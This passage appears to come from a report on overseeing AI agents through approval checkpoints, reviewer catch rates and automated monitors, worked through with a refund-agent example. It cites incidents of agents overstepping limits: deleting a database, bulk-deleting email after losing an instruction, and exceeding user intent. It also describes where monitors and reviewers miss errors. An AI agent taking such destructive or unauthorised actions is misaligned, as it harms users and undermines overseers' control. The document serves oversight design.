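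Some harms do not appear in the retailer's accounts. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer keeps the money, so L is zero and the formula never requires a check. Even if the retailer counts the customer's €150 as a loss, it is below the €444 threshold. But the 1% error rate covers only wrong payments, and the rate for refusals may be different. If 5% of refusals were wrong, the threshold would fall to €89 and a €150 refusal should wait for a person. Some harms, such as accusing an honest customer of fraud, have no sensible price, so the retailer has to decide without the formula that a person must approve those actions.

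The calculation also considers each case separately. The wrong payments under the outdated refund rule were each too small to justify a check, but together they cost €22,500. The remedy is to have a person review changes to the rule. Even if only 1% of rule changes were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of those, checking a change that could do that much damage would prevent an average loss of €135. This checkpoint would miss a rule that goes out of date without anyone changing it, so the retailer would still need to check a sample of finished cases.

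### Four ways to ask for approval

A deployer can ask people to approve every action, the plan, or only consequential actions, or it can let the agent ask when it is unsure.

If a person approves every action, nobody has to predict which ones will be dangerous. Such approval was common in April, when Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was running, mostly for single commands or tool calls. The prompts often showed only the raw command on a single line, and some gave no context at all.

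For the refund workflow, this would mean 24,000 prompts a day. At ten seconds each, they would occupy eleven reviewers, half as many as it would take to check every request properly. In ten seconds, a reviewer would not have time to notice that Anna Novak wrote about a kettle but the order was for a coat.

Approving a plan lets a person make one larger decision instead of many small ones, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. But an agent can still make mistakes when it carries out a sound plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a technology company tasks to complete with Magentic-UI, an agent that lets users edit its plan and requires approval for irreversible actions. On one task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve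 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study of twelve people, participants who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

Plan approval would help the retailer even less, because the plan is the same twelve steps every time, and the agent followed them correctly for the wrong Anna Novak. Approving a plan is worthwhile when the agent chooses the method and a second checkpoint covers the result. For example, people review the plan that Devin, a programming agent, makes at the start and the code changes it proposes at the end.

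Under the calculation, a person should approve only consequential actions, but this relies on someone sorting the actions well. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while fine ones become a burden to maintain. A more worrying result comes from an experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who wrote policies in advance, based on the consequences of actions, blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. Most of the overreach went ahead because a person explicitly approved it at the time.

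That result counts against leaving each user to write the categories, but less against having a deployer write them once, test them on past cases and correct them. Deployers should be wary of letting software learn the categories from users' habits, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests for actions that a user always approves. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. Permissions granted this way also tend to accumulate. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

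Letting the agent ask when it is unsure requires the least effort, and the questions come up where the task is ambiguous. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments.

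An agent that is confidently wrong will not ask a person. Acting on a false premise was the most common cause of failure in Zhao and colleagues' study, and an agent doing so has no reason to ask. The retailer would do better to have software trigger the question when it detects a specific condition, such as a name search that returns two customers. The agent's own questions are a useful supplement to such triggers but cannot reliably replace them.

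### When every step has approval and the outcome does not

All four arrangements can fail in a way Huang (2026) describes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. Users authorise a task in ordinary language, and permission systems authorise operations, such as running a command or changing a record. But nobody authorises the outcomes, where the harm arises. Huang writes that a record of approvals might contain 47 green lights without showing what they lead to.

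Huang's examples include the Replit agent that deleted a database and an Amazon coding tool whose decision to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment caused a 13-hour outage. In another case, a researcher at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and then wait for her decision. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

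Having a person approve the agent's plan would solve only part of the problem. A reviewer might have caught the deletion at Amazon beforehand if the plan had mentioned it. But the researcher at Meta had in effect set a plan, and the agent lost it. A plan reliably constrains an agent only if software outside the agent enforces it. Agents also revise their plans as they work, so the original approval covers less and less of the work unless major changes go back to a person for approval.

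A limit on total deletions would have worked better for the emails, because software can stop an agent after twenty deletions without judging whether any one of them was right. The refund agent could have a similar cap on what it pays out per day or per customer. But such caps miss slow faults. Five extra wrong payments would not stand out among 2,000 requests, and a cap low enough to catch them would stop the agent on any busy day.

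A cap also doesn't help when a single operation does the damage. The Amazon outage fits Huang's argument less well because one operation was decisive, and a checkpoint on deleting live environments would have shown it to an engineer. The hardest cases combine different operations that are each routine, such as opening a customer's file and then emailing an outside address. Someone has to look at the sequence to see a data leak, but Wang, Li and Tian found no product that gave users even an overview of the permissions they had granted during a session.

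Huang points to a proposal from Google DeepMind that people should delegate a task to an agent only if software can verify the outcome. The retailer cannot fully meet that standard, because no database records whether a kettle arrived broken. But it can list conditions that every correct refund satisfies. The message must match the order, as suggested earlier, the total refunded must not exceed what the customer paid, and the item must not have been refunded already. Software can test these conditions just before the payment, whatever steps the agent took. These tests address the part of Huang's problem that someone thought to describe in advance. For the rest, a person has to look at outcomes across many cases.

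### What agent products do

Products that sort actions into tiers increasingly let software decide on actions in the middle tier. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent for using websites, asked the user to confirm actions with real consequences. It required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email and declined some high-risk tasks. Newer programming agents ask a person much less often.

| Product and setting | Goes ahead without review | Software decides | A person decides |
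|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Steps without real consequences | Refusal of some high-risk tasks | Actions with real consequences |
| PegasusAI Studio, "approve" setting | Reading; edits in the user's workflow and data folders | None | Other changes; every workflow submission |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reading and searching; edits in the project folder | Most other actions, including shell commands | When the agent asks after a block; all prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
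| Codex, Auto-review | Actions inside a restricted environment (a sandbox) | Actions that cross its boundary | When the agent stops after a refusal |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval to go outside it. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

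Both companies acknowledge that their reviewers make mistakes. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of artificial test cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of real cases of this kind, though the sample had only 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

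One incident in Anthropic's log resembles the Novak case. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job whose name matched most closely and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed auto mode to block such guesses. But to prevent manipulation, its reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the results of those calls. If the retailer used the same design, the reviewer would see a message about a kettle and a command to pay for an order, but it couldn't see that the order was for a coat.

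The responses a checkpoint offers also matter. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, reject or edit an action. A reviewer could edit the action to correct the customer named in it and let the case continue. Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, since an agent may respond to the rejection of a single action by trying another way to do the same thing.

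### The dispute over approving every action

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather have regulators ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and gains from fewer interruptions, but other evidence also supports its argument. Yan's participants approved most of the overreach they were shown, and OpenAI saw its users disable prompts that came too often.

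The case for mandatory approval is much stronger when a rule covers only high-stakes decisions. Some actions leave no time to intervene, as in the runs that locked in at the decisive error itself. A person watching an agent refuse a benefit or order a drug may learn of the mistake only after it has taken effect. Most of Anthropic's evidence also comes from programming, and the company notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

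The strongest reason to require approval by law is that a deployer that weighs only its own losses will never check wrongful refusals, however accurate its figures, because other people bear the harm. A legal duty changes that incentive in a way that better technology does not. A duty to obtain approval is also easier to enforce than a duty to keep people "in a position to intervene", because an inspector can check whether someone approved a decision before it took effect.

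Wang, Li and Tian add that some decisions depend on facts that only people have, such as what a user meant by a vague request. The kinds of mistakes Anthropic's reviewer makes support this argument. Their appeal to industry practice, however, is out of date. They wrote in the spring that no deployed product relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but since August Claude Code has by default left most such judgments to a language model.

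Under a duty of this kind, reviewers can still approve actions without thinking, so it should come with evidence that they catch errors. The duty need not conflict with Anthropic's position, because the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The remaining disagreement is over who decides which actions count as high-stakes, and whether a deployer may drop the check when it becomes inconvenient. For the retailer, a duty to approve all twelve steps would bring back the 24,000 prompts a day. A duty to approve only refusals would be far lighter. If the agent refuses 200 requests a day, reviewing them would cost €533 and occupy two or three reviewers.

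## Make sure the reviewer can catch errors

The retailer's plan to check only large refunds assumes that reviewers catch 60% of the wrong payments they see. If they did as badly as Anthropic's paid testers, the checkpoint would cost more than it saved. The retailer's records would look the same either way, with a person's approval beside every large payment.

### The job that automation leaves to people

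*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described much of this problem in process plants and on flight decks, long before AI agents existed. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. This is harder than the routine work that was automated.

The operator also loses the practice of doing the routine work. Physical skills fade with disuse, and so does knowledge, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. A refund department may be in the same position. Clerks who spent years deciding refunds know which delivery records tend to be wrong, but someone hired to approve an agent's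 decisions may never learn this.

Reviewers also struggle to stay alert for rare errors. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 work, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. At four minutes a check, a refund reviewer gets through seven or eight requests in that time. If 1% of requests are wrong, more than 90% of these half-hours contain no error. Reading a case is more active than watching a dial, so the limit may not carry over exactly, but activity doesn't guarantee attention. Bainbridge noted that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can likewise tick a box marked "order compared with message" without noticing what either one says.

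A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", since the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. This is only partly true of refunds. A reviewer cannot retrace every look-up the agent made, but she can see that a message about a kettle does not belong with an order for a coat.

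### How agents wear down their overseers

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They point out that someone supervising an agent often has another job at the same time. She wants a result from the agent, but she also has to follow its plan, judge each action as an expert would and foresee what could go wrong. The agent keeps interrupting her with requests for approval, most of them harmless, and she develops approval fatigue.

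People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests. Other users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. People keep using these shortcuts because they usually work. They fail in the case of the Anna Novak refund, where the plan was sound and the agent's account of it would have read well.

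The evidence that skills decline is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of sustained AI use, including early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, but writing essays is very different from supervising an agent. The danger they describe is most plausible for newcomers, who may never learn enough to check the work well.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve whatever is short, confident and easy to skim. If a provider trains its models on users' approvals, training would favour such output, and later reviewers would have even less information to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

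One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as the work proceeds. That explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that individual reviewers get worse at it over months. A deployer can check whether its own staff get worse by repeatedly measuring the share of errors they catch.

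### What people miss when they check an agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people check an agent's work in three studies of twelve people each. In the first, most attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed this, although the cart held two. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

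The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The specification also took longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

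For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues improved the specification and linked each item to the agent's log. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task. The first two rows below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

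| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers found | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when finding an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People worked faster and felt more confident with the new display, but they did not find more errors. With so few participants, a real improvement could have gone undetected. The clearest effect in the data was the rise in misplaced confidence, but its size is also uncertain.

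That confidence probably arose because the display relied on the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's log, so a requirement the agent falsely claimed to have met appeared with a green check mark. A refund screen built this way would show check marks beside "customer identified", "reported within 14 days" and "amount matches order" for the wrong Anna Novak.

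Length makes such errors even harder to find. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* describes agents' plans of a hundred lines or more, written with complete confidence, with the mistake somewhere in the middle. He writes from experience and offers no measurements, but his description fits what the participants went through. The retailer can avoid both problems by having ordinary software copy the customer's message and the order from the retailer's systems and show them side by side. The reviewer then sees "kettle" next to "coat", whatever the agent concluded.

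Participants found 54% of the wrong answers under good conditions. They dealt with one case at a time, they knew their only task was to judge it, and half the answers were wrong. A refund reviewer who sees one wrong payment in a hundred will probably do worse.

### Professionals who accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. It can lead people to act on bad advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Most of the recent experiments come from medicine and test the effect of bad advice.

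*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

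NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include people who never saw its advice. They also include the three cases with sound recommendations, which suggests that the effect was larger in the cases with flawed ones. But the comparison group had access to correct advice, so part of the gap may reflect the help that advice gave. The trial cannot show how physicians would have done without AI.

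*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the harm done by wrong AI advice. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned an estimate that the expert had got right alone. The AI still improved performance overall. Under time pressure, experts relied on the AI more, and these reversals were no more frequent but produced larger errors.

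Some experiments find much stronger effects. As *Augmentation or erosion* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

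The studies' designs partly explain why one figure is 7% and another is a drop of 60 points. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which an expert had already reached the right answer alone, while Dratsch's readers saw the system's suggestion before committing to an answer and had just watched it be right ten times in a row. A refund reviewer is more like Dratsch's readers, because she sees the agent's decision first and has watched the agent be right about 99% of the time.

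Experience seems to help, but how much varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features as suspicious. Of the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. The study had only a few readers at each level, so it does not prove that experience protects people, and Dratsch's very experienced radiologists were still substantially affected.

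A person can also judge the facts correctly but defer to the AI when deciding what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents in breast imaging. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate. A retailer that asks reviewers only to confirm facts may miss this, so it should also record what they decide.

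Not every study finds that people trust AI too much. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found that members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a colleague. But final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% versus 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

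These results show that people don't always defer to machines. How much they defer depends partly on how hard it is to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. If approving a refund takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, the retailer is discouraging corrections in the same way.

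### When more checks catch fewer errors

If attention runs out, a reviewer's hundredth check is worth less than her first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this for agents that run commands on a computer. A guard program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer, who tires as the checks add up. The chance that she catches a dangerous action after $\ell$ checks is

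$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

Here C is her capacity, the number of checks she can make before her attention starts to slip. She catches every error in the first C checks. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further check, until it levels off at 20%. If C is 25, this happens at the 65th check.

According to the formula, adding checks can reduce the number of errors a reviewer catches. Suppose a refund reviewer with a capacity of 25 receives 50 requests in which the name search found several customers, and 10% of them are wrong. On average she catches 87% of the errors, or 4.4 of 5. A cautious manager then adds 40 ordinary requests, of which 1% are wrong, and mixes them evenly through her day. The 90 requests contain 5.4 errors, but she now catches only 60% of them on average, or 3.2, because the extra checks use up attention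 that the risky requests needed.

The order of the queue matters as much as its length. If she handled the 50 risky requests first, adding the other 40 could do no harm in this model, and she would catch slightly more errors in total. Sorting the queue by risk takes almost no work, though customers with ordinary requests would wait longer.

Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately difficult actions. With a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions (42%) got through when the guard sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer. When the reviewer had to check everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. Doubling the capacity to 50 raised the best setting to 72%.

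This is a simulation, not a trial with people. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The curve also overstates reviewers' accuracy at the start, because people make mistakes even when fresh, and it omits recovery after a break. The model can show that extra checks may do harm, but the retailer cannot use it to determine whether its reviewers tire after 25 requests or 250.

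### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A deployer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing cases with known mistakes into the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. Mitchell and colleagues call such cases canaries.

If the retailer's reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. A sample of 50 leaves considerable uncertainty, which a 95% confidence interval expresses. With n planted errors, an observed rate $\hat{p}$ and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

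$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 30 of 50, the interval is about 46–72%. With 120 of 200, the estimate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to 53–67%.

Whether 50 planted errors are enough depends on the decision. If reviewers catch 46% of errors, a check saves more than it costs on refunds above about €580. If they catch 72%, that threshold falls to about €370. At both rates the retailer should check refunds of €1,500 and leave those of €150, so a larger test would not change that decision. Fifty planted errors are far too few for ranking staff, however. If three reviewers share them and one catches 10 of her 17, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 78%.

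The planted cases should resemble real mistakes. The retailer can take them from past complaints or from its table of possible errors, such as a wrong customer, an outdated rule or a missing delivery record. Missing information deserves special care. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing tools. Every tool missed the same seven errors, all of which were passages that Litvak had deleted. People may miss different errors than these tools do, but a test made up only of visibly wrong entries could also overstate how well people catch errors. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match the mistakes in real papers, and the same doubt applies to any test of this kind.

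Planted errors must also be rare. Bainbridge rejected the idea of keeping operators alert by making the system fail more often, because they would stop trusting the system. If the retailer plants two errors a day among its 200 large requests, it collects 50 in 25 days and spends about €133 on checking them. Even this doubles the number of wrong payments that reviewers see, which may make them a little more watchful. If the retailer planted all 50 in one test day, it would learn much less about how well reviewers catch errors on an ordinary day.

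Software has to stop any planted payment that a reviewer approves, or the test will send real money to the wrong person. The retailer should also count how many correct refunds the reviewers reject. Someone who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate, and the West Point experiment suggests that rejecting good advice is also a common mistake.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials of scientific peer review in which reviewers noticed only a quarter to a third of the faults that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Training the reviewers made little difference. A scientific paper is much harder to check than a refund, but the trials are still a reason not to assume that reviewers will catch 60% of errors just because they are qualified and conscientious.

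Between tests, deployers can use signals that are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers may turn the data into performance ratings, and that people learn to satisfy a measure once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer can keep a screen open for four minutes without reading it. When a reviewer misses a planted error, Mitchell and colleagues propose a break, a change of task or retraining. Staff are more likely to cooperate with a test that leads to those than with one that leads to a reprimand.

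### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some proposed remedies have been through experiments with people, while others rest on a model or on what is known about attention and skill.

| Remedy | Support |
|---|---|
| Warning from a separate system | Randomised trial with physicians |
| Independent first judgement | Experiments in medical imaging, without a comparison that isolates its effect |
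| Fewer and better-chosen checks | Simulation |
| Protected time | Indirect, from an experiment on time pressure |
| Evidence before the recommendation | Proposed, on the basis of research on anchoring |
| Rotation, breaks and practice without the system | Proposed, on the basis of research on vigilance and skill loss |

The warning has the best evidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged the judgments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval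 1.4 to 13.9).

The improvement is about half of the 14 points lost to wrong advice in the 2025 trial, but the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, so the comparison is loose. The two parts of the warning were shown together, so the effect of each is unknown. A traffic light's accuracy also depends on the systems behind it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes. For refunds, automatically comparing the message with the order, as suggested earlier, would give a more independent warning than asking a second language model.

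To make an independent first judgement, the reviewer decides before she sees the agent's decision. This should counter anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her own towards it. But the AI can still influence her if she can change her answer afterwards. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-rays answered first and then got feedback from an AI. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students.

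The retailer could keep most of the benefit by recording the first answer and sending any disagreement with the agent to a colleague. The reviewer must start from the customer's message, though. If she starts from the file the agent selected, she repeats its mistake about which Anna Novak sent the message, and her judgement is not independent.

Showing the evidence before the recommendation is a milder version of the same idea, and it takes no extra time. But the reviewer can scroll past the evidence, so it probably achieves less. Mitchell and colleagues also mention early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A deployer that judges a new screen by staff satisfaction may therefore discard it even if it works better than the old one.

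Turan's simulation is the only evidence for this way of sending reviewers fewer cases, but the retailer has a separate reason to do it, because checking ordinary refunds costs more than it saves. Protecting reviewers' time needs firmer management. Ninety four-minute checks fill six hours, so if a busy season raises the number to 180, reviewers have two minutes for each. Rosbach and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers would then rely more on the agent and make larger errors when it misled them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward output. A retailer that can't hire more reviewers for the season should let large refunds wait longer instead of halving the time for each check.

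The oldest proposal is to have reviewers practice without the system. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator where that is impractical. A refund reviewer could spend half an hour a day deciding requests from scratch, which would cost €20 in pay. Rotating between tasks and taking regular breaks cost less, and the case for them is strongest where reviewers spend whole days approving work that is almost always right.

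The retailer can test any of these changes on its own staff by planting errors before and after making it. With 50 planted errors in each period, a rise in the share caught from 60% to 80% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. Detecting a smaller improvement would require more planted errors.

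## Detect errors in work that nobody checked beforehand

The retailer's reviewers check the 200 large refunds, and the agent closes the day's other 1,800 requests without review. At the assumed error rate, about 18 of those end in a wrong payment. The retailer accepts scattered losses of that size because checking every case would cost more. It has much less reason to accept a fault that repeats every day and takes an hour to fix.

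An organization can find errors in work that nobody checked beforehand by reviewing a random sample of finished cases, comparing the agent's results with a record that someone else keeps, running software that looks for signs of trouble, or learning from customer complaints.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose a fault makes the agent pay wrongly on 0.5% of refunds, or ten a day at €150 each. Every day, reviewers check 40 finished cases drawn at random from all 2,000, and they notice 60% of the errors they see. Any one check then has a 0.005 × 0.6 = 0.3% chance of catching the fault. The chance that at least one of the day's checks catches it is

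$$1 - 0.997^{40} \approx 11\%$$

With that daily chance, the fault runs for 8.8 days on average and costs about €13,200. With 80 checks a day, it runs for 4.7 days and costs about €7,000. The extra 40 checks cost €107 a day, so they save more than they cost if a fault of this size starts more often than about once every two months.

Luck greatly affects how much such a fault costs. The reviewers catch half of these faults within six days, but one in twenty is still running after 25 days, by which time it has cost €37,500.

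Rare faults take the longest to find. Reviewers check a sample of 2% of cases and notice 60% of the errors in it, so they have a 1.2% chance of catching any given wrong payment. On average, the agent makes more than 80 wrong payments before a reviewer catches one, regardless of how often the fault occurs. That takes a little over a week if the agent makes ten wrong payments a day, but nearly three months if it makes one a day.

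The retailer is more likely to catch errors if it knows where they tend to occur. Suppose all ten wrong payments fall among 100 daily requests with no delivery record. If reviewers draw their 40 cases from that group, they have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one on the first day. But they would miss any error outside that group. Drawing 30 cases from suspect groups and 10 from all requests gives some protection against a wrong guess.

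### When a caught error looks like any other

These figures assume that reviewers will recognize the fault from one caught case. Often they won't, because the agent makes its usual 20 scattered errors a day in addition to the ten the fault causes. In 40 checks a day, reviewers catch an average of 0.24 errors without the fault and 0.36 with it. Over 30 days, that is about 7 errors versus 11, and even without the fault, they would catch 11 or more in about one month in nine.

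If the retailer only counts errors, it needs a long time to tell the difference. Let b be the number of scattered errors that reviewers catch per day and f the number they catch because of the fault. To have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the retailer needs roughly

$$T = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{b} + 0.842\sqrt{b+f}}{f}\right)^2$$

days of sampling. With b = 0.24 and f = 0.12, that is 119 days, by which time the fault has cost nearly €180,000.

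The retailer can avoid most of this delay by finding out why each caught error happened. Reviewers catch only about one every three days, so spending two hours on each would cost an average of €29 a day. The investigator traces the payment back to the step that went wrong, then looks at other refunds with the same feature, such as all those paid under the same rule. The average delay returns to 8.8 days if this always exposes the fault, and is about 17 days if staff need a second similar case before they suspect a pattern.

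Some errors will go unnoticed however large the sample is. The 60% catch rate is an average, and tests with planted errors can show how it varies by kind of error. A reviewer who sees only the customer file that the agent selected will almost never notice a refund to the wrong Anna Novak, whether she checks 40 cases or 80. The retailer must also sample from all closed requests, because a sample of payments alone will never include a wrongful refusal.

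### Comparing results with an independent record

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. Refunds are easier to check because other people's records often contain evidence of what happened.

Suppose the retailer requires customers to send back damaged goods. The warehouse then lists what arrived and who sent it, without the agent's involvement. Comparing that list with the refunds would expose the Novak error twice, because one customer returned a kettle and got no refund, and another got a refund for a coat without returning it.

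Software can make this comparison for every refund, so the result does not depend on which cases a reviewer samples. People only have to check the mismatches. If 3% of 2,000 daily refunds fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a parcel still in the post, people have 60 of these to check a day, at a cost of €160. How soon an error is detected depends on the slower record, which here has to wait for the parcel to come back.

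Two records can confirm each other only if the same mistake could not have produced both, so independence matters more than the number of records. If the agent chose the wrong customer, the retailer's bank statement and the agent's log would still both show €150 going to the same account, because both follow from the agent's choice.

Comparing records is a poor way to catch errors of judgment. When the agent applies an outdated refund rule, the customer returns the goods, the bank pays the money and every record agrees. Comparison also requires a second record, which many refusals lack. The retailer could check refusals for missing parcels against the carrier's own list of lost parcels, but there may be nothing to check when a customer says that her kettle does not work. A mismatch does not prove that a refund was wrong, so someone has to find out why the records differ before the retailer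 demands its money back.

### What an automated monitor catches

A monitor is software that reads an agent's record and flags runs that seem to have gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a monitor on the programming runs in which they had marked lock-in, the point after which no run recovered. The monitor was given only the opening part of a run and had to classify whether the run had already locked in. The test used 2,659 such openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

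When the monitor raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time (its precision). But it flagged only 18.2% of the cases in which a run had already locked in (its recall). Recall rose to 28.8% when the researchers gave it the task's main requirements as well as the task's name. The improvement depended on the kind of error:

| Cause of the failure | Recall with the task's name only | Recall with the requirements |
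|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| Unverified assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of knowledge or ability | 12% | 30% |
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |

A monitor can detect an obstacle from the agent's behaviour, such as repeated error messages, but a neglected requirement leaves no such sign. To catch the omission, the monitor needs information about what the agent should have done. For refunds, that means the current rules from their official source. If the monitor uses the copy that the agent retrieved and that copy is outdated, it will mark an incorrect refund as correct.

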